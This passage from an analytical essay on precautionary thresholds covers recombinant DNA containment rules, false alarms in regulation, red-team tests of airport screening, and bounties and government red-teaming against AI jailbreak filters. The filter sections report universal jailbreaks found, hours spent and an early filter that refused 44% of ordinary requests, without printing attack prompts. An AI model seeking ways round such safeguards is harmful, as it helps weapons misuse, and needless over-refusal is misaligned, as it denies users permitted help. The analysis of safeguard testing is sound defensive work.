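Lead times vary with the safeguard. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict access quickly, but it cannot recall stolen or published copies. Nobody can give a reliable lead time for a safeguard that has not yet been invented. Even for walls and gates, the Environment Agency had to add ten years to the time it allowed between choosing a barrier and having it in operation.

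However, a developer can stop training a model, or keep it unreleased, until the safeguards are ready, whereas the Environment Agency cannot stop the sea from rising while it builds. If the developer does so and the safeguards take longer than expected, the product is delayed but the public is not exposed. But a pause covers only the developer's own models, and a rival's may continue to improve. Defences that other people have to build, such as hospital capacity for an epidemic or repairs to vulnerable software, therefore still need a trigger that leaves enough time to build them.

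## Rules for recombinant DNA research: containment before evidence of harm

The Thames planners could wait for a trigger because they understood flooding and could watch the water rise. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, but they had no similar warning sign to watch. The resulting recombinant DNA had never harmed anyone, and nobody knew whether it could. The biologists decided to apply a precautionary threshold, which meant requiring protection first and investigating the danger afterwards.

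### From one postponed experiment to federal rules

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the result into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned him to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the official who issued the American rules, reports that Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* step.

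Within two years a newly isolated enzyme had made it much easier to splice DNA from different sources. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them. The first would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

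The voluntary pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They voted to resume most of the work with safeguards. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped to write the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause to end without such detailed restrictions.

An advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules the next day, and the NIH issued full guidelines in mid-1976. The guidelines bound only institutions that received federal money for the research, so private companies complied only if they chose to. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate, according to Talbot's *Development of the National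 Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

### Matching experiments to containment

The conference's main principle was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. This was awkward, because Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, admitted to "our ignorance of the probability that the anticipated dangers will manifest themselves". They asked instead what the worst plausible product of each experiment would be, and sorted the experiments into four levels, with a fifth group that nobody should yet attempt:

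| Level | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Copying random fragments of mammal DNA in bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that draws air inward, weakened bacteria |
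| High | Giving a virulent human pathogen resistance to another antibiotic | Air locks, showers, safety cabinets with filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Deferred | Copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, or genes for toxins | None considered adequate |

Mammal DNA required moderate containment because it might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. Fish and frog DNA seemed less likely to contain them, so it needed only low containment unless the organism made a known toxin or something similar. These judgements of likelihood ranked the experiments but put no number on any of them. A piece of mammal DNA stayed at the moderate level until researchers had purified it and found it harmless, and then they could work with it at the low level.

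The NIH turned the four levels into detailed specifications called P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, while scientists in a P4 laboratory worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. Anthropic later modelled its AI Safety Levels on a similar scale of biosafety levels.

The guidelines also required biological containment, using organisms that would die if they escaped. Most researchers used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For riskier work they needed versions that depended on nutrients scarce in nature and were sensitive to sunlight and to the bile acids in the gut. A spill would then be less dangerous, and researchers using a well-tested weak strain could work in less elaborate rooms.

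Biologists could measure how well a weakened organism survived, though not the chance that a new one would cause disease. The NIH's standard for the first grade of specially weakened strains, as worded in a later edition of *Appendix I. Biological Containment*, allows no more than one cell in 100 million to pass on the added DNA under conditions that imitate the outside world. A dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so ten litres contain about ten trillion, and up to 100,000 of them could pass on the DNA within that limit. This helps explain why Berg and colleagues wanted to defer cultures larger than ten litres if the product might be harmful.

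The containment levels depended heavily on who set them. One working group at Asilomar put every experiment with random fragments of animal DNA in its highest hazard class, but the final statement put even mammal DNA at the moderate level. In the group on animal viruses, only Andrew Lewis wanted scientists to wait for safer carriers of the DNA. A day later the whole group endorsed biological as well as physical containment. Few of the experts had the most relevant experience. When Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked the members of another panel which of them had handled bacteria capable of causing epidemics, they admitted they had probably had too little practice. However, once the NIH published a list, two laboratories planning the same experiment would usually find the same level.

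### How the NIH relaxed the rules

The first major evidence for relaxing the rules concerned E. coli K-12, which doctors had isolated from a patient in the 1920s and laboratories had used widely since. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. A typical experiment added one gene or less to a bacterium that already had thousands, but causing disease usually takes many genes. Anderson and a colleague had already presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass its added DNA to other gut bacteria, but Fredrickson thought the debate there had moved too fast for people to absorb such calculations.

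Biologists also discovered that many animal genes are interrupted by stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot edit out. A bacterium that picked up a random animal gene would therefore rarely make a working protein from it. Talbot credits recombinant DNA research with helping to establish this. A complete ban would have delayed the evidence that made some of the restrictions unnecessary.

The NIH took 18 months after Falmouth to revise its guidelines. It published a 136-page proposal, held a public hearing and considered 170 responses before issuing the new version in December 1978. The revised guidelines lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. They also created a procedure for making further changes, and the NIH then made changes about every three months. At the same time, the NIH brought more outsiders into the system. Its advisory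 committee, originally 14 scientists, grew to 25 members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at the NIH later directly tested the fear behind Berg's postponed experiment. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA. In 1979 they reported in *Science* that mice fed or injected with the bacteria did not become infected. This was good evidence, but only about one virus and one way of carrying its DNA.

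About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used the K-12 strain, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), so changes to the rules for K-12 affected most of the field. In 1980 the NIH stopped requiring many researchers who used the strain to send it details of their experiments, and then lowered the physical containment requirements. In July 1981 the advisory committee voted to exempt research with K-12 and a few other organisms.

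The order of events complicates the claim that experiments justified the relaxation. The NIH completed its plan for a risk assessment programme only in September 1979, nine months after the first major revision. In 1978 its officials were relying mainly on expert judgement and long experience with K-12. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), a study of the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain, the historian Susan Wright rejects the view that policy simply followed the science. Companies had begun to see commercial uses for the technique, and much scientific uncertainty remained. Commercial pressure may well have made officials more willing to relax the rules, but it can't explain why no disaster followed.

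### What an absence of accidents can show

By 1983 scientists had produced millions of recombinant DNA clones in thousands of laboratories, and Talbot reported that "no actual hazard has been demonstrated". That record has at least two explanations: the experiments were never dangerous, or they were dangerous but the precautions worked. We would expect accident-free years under strict rules in either case, so more of them cannot show which explanation is correct.

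Relaxing the rules can. Suppose someone starts by considering three possibilities equally likely, and suppose that a real danger without effective precautions would have a 90% chance of causing a noticeable accident in each period:

| Possibility | At the start | After a quiet period under strict rules | After another under relaxed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no danger | 33% | 48% | 90% |
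| There is a danger, and strict rules prevent accidents | 33% | 48% | 9% |
| There is a danger, and strict rules do not prevent accidents | 33% | 5% | 1% |

A period without harm under strict rules makes it unlikely that a real danger is escaping them, but leaves it equally probable that the rules are containing a danger or that none exists. Only a second period without harm, after the rules are relaxed, favours the view that there was no danger. The years after 1978 provided such a test for E. coli K-12, and the result was reassuring.

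The result does not extend to experiments that stayed under tight control, because the NIH relaxed the rules first where it expected the least harm. The safety record of E. coli K-12 does not show that copying a smallpox gene in an open laboratory would be safe. Slow harms could also escape notice. Early polio vaccine had been contaminated with SV40, a monkey virus. By 1973 scientists had seen no change in cancer rates among the several million people exposed to it, but they still thought a fuller search was needed.

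Even a very long safety record is weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. A million clones without an accident would show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk per clone is below about three in a million. If an accident would kill a million people, a risk just below that limit still implies an average of about three deaths per clone. This calculation also assumes that the clones are independent tests, although most of them were in the same harmless strain.

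Fredrickson argued that anyone judging the Asilomar conference should ignore both the later absence of accidents and the later benefits of the research. This is fair to the participants, who had neither piece of evidence in 1975. But people choosing between methods also need to know how often precautions turn out to be necessary, which requires looking at outcomes.

### Weak and strong precaution

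The precautionary principle is the general idea behind such rules. In its weak form, a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone protection. Governments accepted a version of this in the 1992 Rio Declaration, limited to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The weak form does not specify when a regulator should act.

In its strong form, the precautionary principle treats uncertainty itself as a reason for protection. If nobody can rule out serious harm, the activity must stop or its supporters must show that it is safe. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature says that activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. The Asilomar scientists did not go this far, making most experiments conditional on containment and deferring only a few.

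The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including precaution. In 1975 nobody could rule out that recombinant DNA would start an epidemic, so the principle would have forbidden the research. But it would also have forbidden a ban, because nobody could rule out that stopping the research would lead to many deaths by preventing new medicines. Within a few years, bacteria carrying recombinant DNA were producing human insulin. Sunstein thought that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others, such as the harm from failing to develop a medicine.

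This problem arose in American preparations for swine flu in 1976. A new strain infected soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. At those rates, there would have been 200 to 400 cases among the vaccinated, rather than the fewer than 40 expected without vaccination. One adviser had suggested a trigger-based plan of making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but others thought that distributing it would then take too long.

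In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied to this kind of objection by limiting when the principle applies. He borrowed a rule called maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and allowed its use only when four conditions hold:

- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the result that the cautious option guarantees.
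- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's version does not forbid everything. A far-fetched story about a precaution causing harm would fail the fourth condition. A ban on all recombinant DNA research would probably fail the second, because society would care a great deal about the lost medicines. Containment fits the second condition better, since its main drawbacks were delay and expensive laboratories.

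But this argument depends on which outcomes count as "realistic". If the laboratory safeguards and the weakened bacteria could realistically both fail, containment has the same worst outcome as having no rules, and maximin gives no reason to prefer it. The Asilomar scientists favoured containment because they judged a double failure much less likely. Tests of how well the bacteria survived partly supported that judgement, but it was still a judgement of likelihood, like the choice of a "reasonable" worst case for the UK's risk register.

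Other philosophers have criticised Gardiner's conditions. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule can capture precaution, and points to the variety of precautionary practices in navigation. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the precautionary principle is better justified by giving extra weight to bad outcomes, which people can do even when they know the probabilities. Suppose one option brings a certain loss of 10, and another has a 1% chance of a loss of 900. The second option's average loss is 9, but someone who gives its bad outcome double weight would count it as 18 and choose the first. This would let a Bayesian be cautious without ignoring probabilities, though someone still has to choose the weight.

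### How often precaution is a false alarm

Critics of the precautionary principle expect it to produce many restrictions on harmless things. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, checked this against 88 alleged examples. They found the examples by searching for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and by interviewing experts, and a few books by critics of regulation provided most of them. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two requirements. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. The 88 cases divide as follows:

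| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The precaution would create another risk | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the swine flu campaign, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and colleagues concluded that fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle.

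The figures do not support such a firm conclusion. Of the 32 cases classed as either real risks or false alarms, 4 (13%) were false alarms. If all the uncertain cases turned out to be harmless, the figure would be 36 out of 64, or 56%. Many may stay uncertain, because it is hard to show that something is harmless. Critics also complain about excessive restrictions on real but minor risks, which the definition leaves out.

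Some of the 28 real risks are also doubtful. Cox, the risk analyst who criticised risk matrices, replied in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that the reviewers sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and treated disputed statistical links as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that such classifications are partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They published the whole list so that others could check it.

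The review also cannot show how often precautions in general are false alarms, because it covers only cases that someone had already complained about in print. Selecting cases this way probably adds false alarms, since it favours restrictions that looked foolish, but it also misses false alarms in which a product disappeared quietly and nobody defended it. Two of the four accepted cases, the vaccination campaign and the extra maize, did not restrict a product.

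The best-known evidence on the other side, the European Environment Agency's two "Late lessons from early warnings" reports, has a similar problem. The reports describe harms that people warned about long before governments acted. *Lessons from health hazards*, the first part of the second volume, includes a chapter on lead in petrol, which American health experts warned about in the 1920s and many countries kept using for decades. Every case in the first volume was an ignored warning that proved right. Its editors asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none they considered suitable.

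These histories show that ignoring a warning can cause great harm, but not how far to trust a new one. Suppose scientists issue 1,000 warnings and 50 prove right. A book about 20 of those 50 would contain only correct warnings, although 95% of all the warnings were wrong. To estimate the proportion of warnings that prove right, researchers would need to list every warning made in a given year, before knowing the results, and follow them all for several decades.

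The 88 cases do not include the 1976 rules on recombinant DNA, although they do include genetically modified organisms, listed as unsettled. The rules for ordinary experiments with K-12 seem to meet the reviewers' definition of a false alarm, since regulators acted on a suspected danger that experts later became confident did not exist. Hansen and Tickner argue that regulators can correct false alarms quickly. The NIH made its first major correction after two and a half years, but it had let the research continue under containment, so scientists could collect the evidence against its rules. By contrast, American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation from the late 1960s until the 1980s.

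## Red-teaming of airport screening and of AI safeguards

The NIH learned that it could safely relax its rules for *E. coli* K-12 by relaxing them and watching for harm. Nobody could responsibly test a defence against terrorists that way, but a red team can attack the defence before terrorists do and report whether it got through. Unlike a cell on a risk matrix, which is a judgement, the report records an observed result. What that result shows about the defence depends on how the organisers set up the exercise.

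### Five choices behind every result

Organisers start by choosing a specific goal, such as getting a mock bomb past the checkpoint, so that it is clear whether the team succeeded. A team told only to "find problems" will always find some. The goal also limits what the exercise can show, because a team that attacks only the checkpoint learns nothing about the staff entrance.

Access is what the testers know and can reach. A tester who has read the screeners' manual has an advantage over most terrorists, so that tester's failure is reassuring. Success by someone who knows nothing about screening is alarming.

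Effort means the number of testers, their skill, and the time and money they have. A locksmith with a day to work may open a lock that a beginner couldn't open in ten minutes.

The rules of a red-team test limit what testers and defenders may do. Real attackers can bribe a guard or keep trying for a year, so forbidding testers to do either makes the defence look stronger than it is. Forbidding defenders to respond to attacks makes it look weaker.

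Red-team tests are harder to score for AI safeguards than for airport screening. A mock bomb either gets through the checkpoint or it doesn't, but an AI model may give only part of a dangerous answer, so evaluators have to decide how much counts as a successful attack.

### Undercover tests at American airports

In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). The investigators worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the parent department of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening. In one test, screeners stopped an investigator after an alarm, searched him and still missed his fake bomb.

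The figure came from officials who had heard the results. CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* reports that government officials then confirmed it to CNN. The TSA keeps the full results secret, so outsiders cannot check the number or see which items got through. If the 70 attempts were a fair sample, screeners were catching between 1% and 12% of such items, at 95% confidence.

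In *TSA*, the inspector general, John Roth (2015), described the design of the tests to Congress that November. His testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. They tested the whole checkpoint under ordinary conditions at eight airports of different sizes, and the results were consistent. They found failures of equipment, procedure and human judgement, and some layers of security were missing.

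The auditors' inexperience matters because the TSA's defence of earlier failures does not apply to untrained testers. In 2013 the agency's head, John Pistole, told Congress that its own testers were "super terrorists" who knew its procedures exactly and could hide things that even the best terrorists could not. That is a fair objection when the testers are experts.

A better defence of the TSA is that screening doesn't have to catch everything. Schneier had argued for years that a moderate chance of being caught may be enough to deter an attack, because a person caught with a bomb faces serious consequences. But in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (2015), he still called the test results bad. If four plotters each carry a weapon, the chance of catching at least one of them is 94% when screeners catch half of all weapons, but 16% at the rate in the tests.

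The tests measured only misses, and none of the published accounts gives how many innocent travellers screeners stopped. The tests also could not show how likely an attack was.

The tests changed decisions. The Homeland Security secretary ordered a plan of action within a day of hearing the first results, and soon moved the TSA's acting head to another post. Roth told Congress that the department had made significant changes to leadership, operations, training and policy, though he could not discuss most of them in public.

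It is less clear that screening improved much. DHS OIG, Roth's office, had already done eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004. In 2014 it found that checked-bag screening had not improved since 2009, although the government had spent more than $550 million on it. In November 2017 ABC News reported that screeners had failed roughly 80% of a new round of checkpoint tests. If that figure and the earlier one are right, screeners went from catching about one item in 25 to one in five.

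According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Congress's auditors later found that progress was slow partly because the TSA's senior leaders did not monitor whether local officials were fixing the problems that covert tests had exposed.

### Anthropic's filters against help with weapons

Anthropic's scaling policy calls for stronger safeguards on any model that could significantly help a novice make biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards Anthropic chose include filters called Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate AI models that check users' messages and the replies of Anthropic's model, Claude, and block dangerous material. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

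The filters are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so occasional help is of limited use.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a private test of a prototype. Anthropic ran the test through HackerOne, which organises rewards for finding security flaws. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Participants had two months to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. Anthropic told them how the system was built and let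 most of them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Of 113 reports, nine succeeded on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best tester reached six by combining several reports. The results depended heavily on the choice of questions, since only four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest.

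Anthropic's summary gives a cautious figure of more than 3,000 hours for the effort. Sharma and colleagues' best estimate is 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active tester, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calculated it from usage logs and testers' reports of their own hours, which the testers may have exaggerated.

One report did appear to answer all ten questions, but Sharma and colleagues did not count it because they traced it to an error in how Anthropic had installed the filters. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of the filters, but an attacker would not care which part of the system had failed. Roth's auditors counted any failure of the checkpoint, whichever part caused it.

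The prototype also raised many false alarms, blocking about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It stopped more than 95% of a large set of computer-generated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude alone. However, computer-generated attacks are a weaker test than attacks by people who adapt to what they see.

Sharma and colleagues argue that even partial success would give a novice little help in completing a project. Suppose a project has ten steps that each need a detailed answer, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting each one. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Their own version of this model, which they call illustrative, assumes that the steps are independent. An attacker who is stuck on one step can look for that answer elsewhere, which would make the true chance higher.

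### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack the filters for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on its website, gives the results:

| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Ten questions about four kinds of weapon | Eight questions about chemical weapons |
| Testers | 183 active, from 405 invited | 339 who passed at least one question |
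| Effort | About 4,720 hours in two months | About 3,700 hours in seven days |
| Feedback | One retry for most of the programme | An automatic grader |
| Main reward | Up to $15,000 a report | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, and 1 borderline |

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants passed them on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

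Anthropic points out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. The grader quickly told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses. Both points are fair, but a determined group could spend much longer than a week and would not stop at the level of detail that earns a prize.

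One universal jailbreak is a success rate of 0.3% among 339 participants, but 0.007% among all 13,960 people who tried the challenge. The lower rate is not reassuring if everyone else can use a jailbreak that one person finds.

### What finding nothing proves

There is a simple formula for the most that a run of failures can show. Suppose every tester has the same chance p of finding a universal jailbreak, and their attempts are independent. The chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

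(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For the private bounty, 3/183 is 1.6%, so the result is consistent with any chance per tester from zero to about one in 60.

The public challenge found a rate of 0.3%, well within that bound. At that rate, there would have been a 58% chance that all 183 private testers failed. Their failure was thus quite likely even if the prototype was no stronger than the version that people beat in February.

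A system can also be almost certain to fail even if each attacker has a low chance of success. If 1,000 people attack and each has a 0.3% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 95%.

Even the 1.6% bound is valid only if the testers were a random sample of attackers, but Anthropic selected them for experience, available time and ethical judgement. Most would-be attackers are probably less skilled, so the bound is probably too high for them. But recruiters may never reach the few who matter most, such as a government's specialists or someone who would rather sell a jailbreak than report it. Suppose one attacker in 1,000 belongs to such a group and would succeed half the time. If nobody from the group enters the bounty, the 183 failures provide no evidence about its success rate, and testing more people from outside the group would not change that.

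The formula also assumes that attackers work alone. If 1,000 attackers each have a 0.1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak and keep their discoveries to themselves, one succeeds on average. If the first to succeed instead publishes a method that works for everybody, there is a 63% chance that all 1,000 can use it, and the average rises to 632. Publication also alerts the developer, so the number who succeed depends heavily on how quickly the developer can respond.

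Counting hours instead of testers doesn't help. Zero successes in 4,720 hours gives an upper bound of about one success per 1,600 hours, which looks more impressive. But that bound assumes each hour is an independent trial, and a tester's twentieth hour builds on the previous nineteen.

### Later tests of Anthropic's filters

For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran similar bounties on four versions of the filters. They counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as an unprotected model's. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak only if it got answers to all eight.

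| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers, as in 2025 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The 2025 design lost its clean record after Anthropic tuned it to block very little ordinary traffic. Testers then found four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the final version, testers found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to discover. The final version refuses 0.05% of ordinary queries, compared with the prototype's 44%.

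The evidence that the final version is harder to beat is weaker. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. At the rate for the third version in the table, they would reveal 1.7 on average, with about a 48% chance of one or none. These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which probably makes the comparison look more precise than it is.

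The bounty found no universal jailbreak in the third version, but a footnote reports that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is more worrying than the statistics, because a developer who had relied on the bounty alone would have missed those jailbreaks.

### What the UK institute and OpenAI found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own specialists attack AI developers' safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), "We try really hard to get the answers out." By December 2025 the team had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

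How long AISI's experts needed to break a model's safeguards is more informative than the fact that they have always succeeded. For biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. This is good evidence that safeguards can improve, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. But seven hours is one working day, and an attacker who gets a jailbreak from someone else doesn't have to repeat the work.

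Progress has also been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributed the improvements to companies' investment in particular defences rather than to more capable models. A strong result on biology therefore shows little about defences against cyberattacks, or about systems with downloadable weights, whose filters users can switch off.

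AISI says its joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards in 2025 revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks, counting human hours will underestimate the effort they can apply.

Later in 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reports. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Every fix creates this problem, because the earlier result no longer describes the product and the same test has not yet been run on the new version.

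One answer is to keep testing. OpenAI describes AISI's work on its biological safeguards, which began in May 2025, as a continuing arrangement rather than a check before one launch. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of computing to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one AI chip for 80 years. Those hours are not interchangeable with hours of an expert's time.

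OpenAI reports that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can overstate a new model's improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its fixed tests use prompts designed to beat earlier models, so those models score badly.

A refusal rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can try again. If each attempt were independent, a model that refuses 91.5% of the time would refuse ten in a row only 41% of the time, and 50 in a row about 1% of the time. In OpenAI's tougher tests, automated attackers adapt to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on these tests too. OpenAI ran them without the filters that protect the public product, so the results probably understate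 how hard the whole system is to beat, though the tests don't measure by how much.

### When a failed attack is reassuring

If the scoring is sound, a successful attack proves a weakness regardless of who made it or how long it took. A failed attack is evidence of safety only against people with similar skill, time and access who attack the same part of the system. Anthropic's bounties, for example, could not provide evidence about traffic on which the filters were not running.

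Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a permanent bounty program that has more than 100 active testers a month and pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The company had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreaks since May 2025. Testers had found some privately, and Anthropic had fixed all but the latest, though more slowly than it had hoped. Its contractors had also searched private online spaces and found none, but Anthropic admits that it cannot easily tell whether none existed or the contractors had not reached the right places.

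Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the goal of having an internal red team that is better at finding jailbreaks than all the bounty participants combined. This is a sensible goal because finding nothing is stronger evidence of safety when the team is more likely to find a flaw if there is one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a safeguard has a serious flaw. If a team that would find it 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 9%. If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%.

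Developers could measure that ability instead of guessing it. Cunningham and colleagues' results already provide a rough check, since the bounty found four universal jailbreaks in the older design but missed those that outside experts found in a later one. Planting known flaws, as with safety cases, would be a better check. Anthropic could then publish, alongside each bounty result, the share of planted flaws that testers found.

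## Anthropic's biological weapons threshold, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic built its filters against help with weapons because of a rule it wrote in 2023. The rule is a precautionary threshold, like the containment rules for recombinant DNA. Anthropic first applied it to a model in 2025 and changed it substantially in 2026. In the meantime, outside researchers ran a large trial to measure how much AI models help novices in a laboratory.

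### The rules of 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It covered only catastrophes, meaning events that kill thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that would not have happened without an AI model. It set out a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely based on biosafety levels:

| Level | What a model can do | Main safeguards |
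|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None |
| 2 | Give some dangerous information, but too unreliably to be useful | Training to refuse harmful requests, and security against opportunistic thieves |
| 3 | Substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone | Security against criminals and terrorists, automated detection of misuse, and expert red-teaming before release |
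| 4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

The levels worked as if-then rules. If tests showed that a model was close to level 3, Anthropic had to have level 3 security in place before it trained the model further, and the remaining safeguards in place before it released the model. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to pause. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

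Anthropic measured the increase in risk against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' AI models out of this baseline, because otherwise each developer could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

### A safety buffer that nobody could measure

Like the Thames planners, Anthropic needed a warning before the danger level was reached. It planned to test for level 3 every three months and whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing that would have been needed to produce a model of the same ability without better training methods. The tests were supposed to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

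Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, and the test is meant to raise the alarm at 100. If the test works as intended, the worst case is that Anthropic tests a model at 99 units, finds nothing, and tests again at 396, when the alarm goes off before the model is dangerous. But if the test raises the alarm only at 200 units, a model that passes at 199 will not be tested again until 796, when it is already dangerous.

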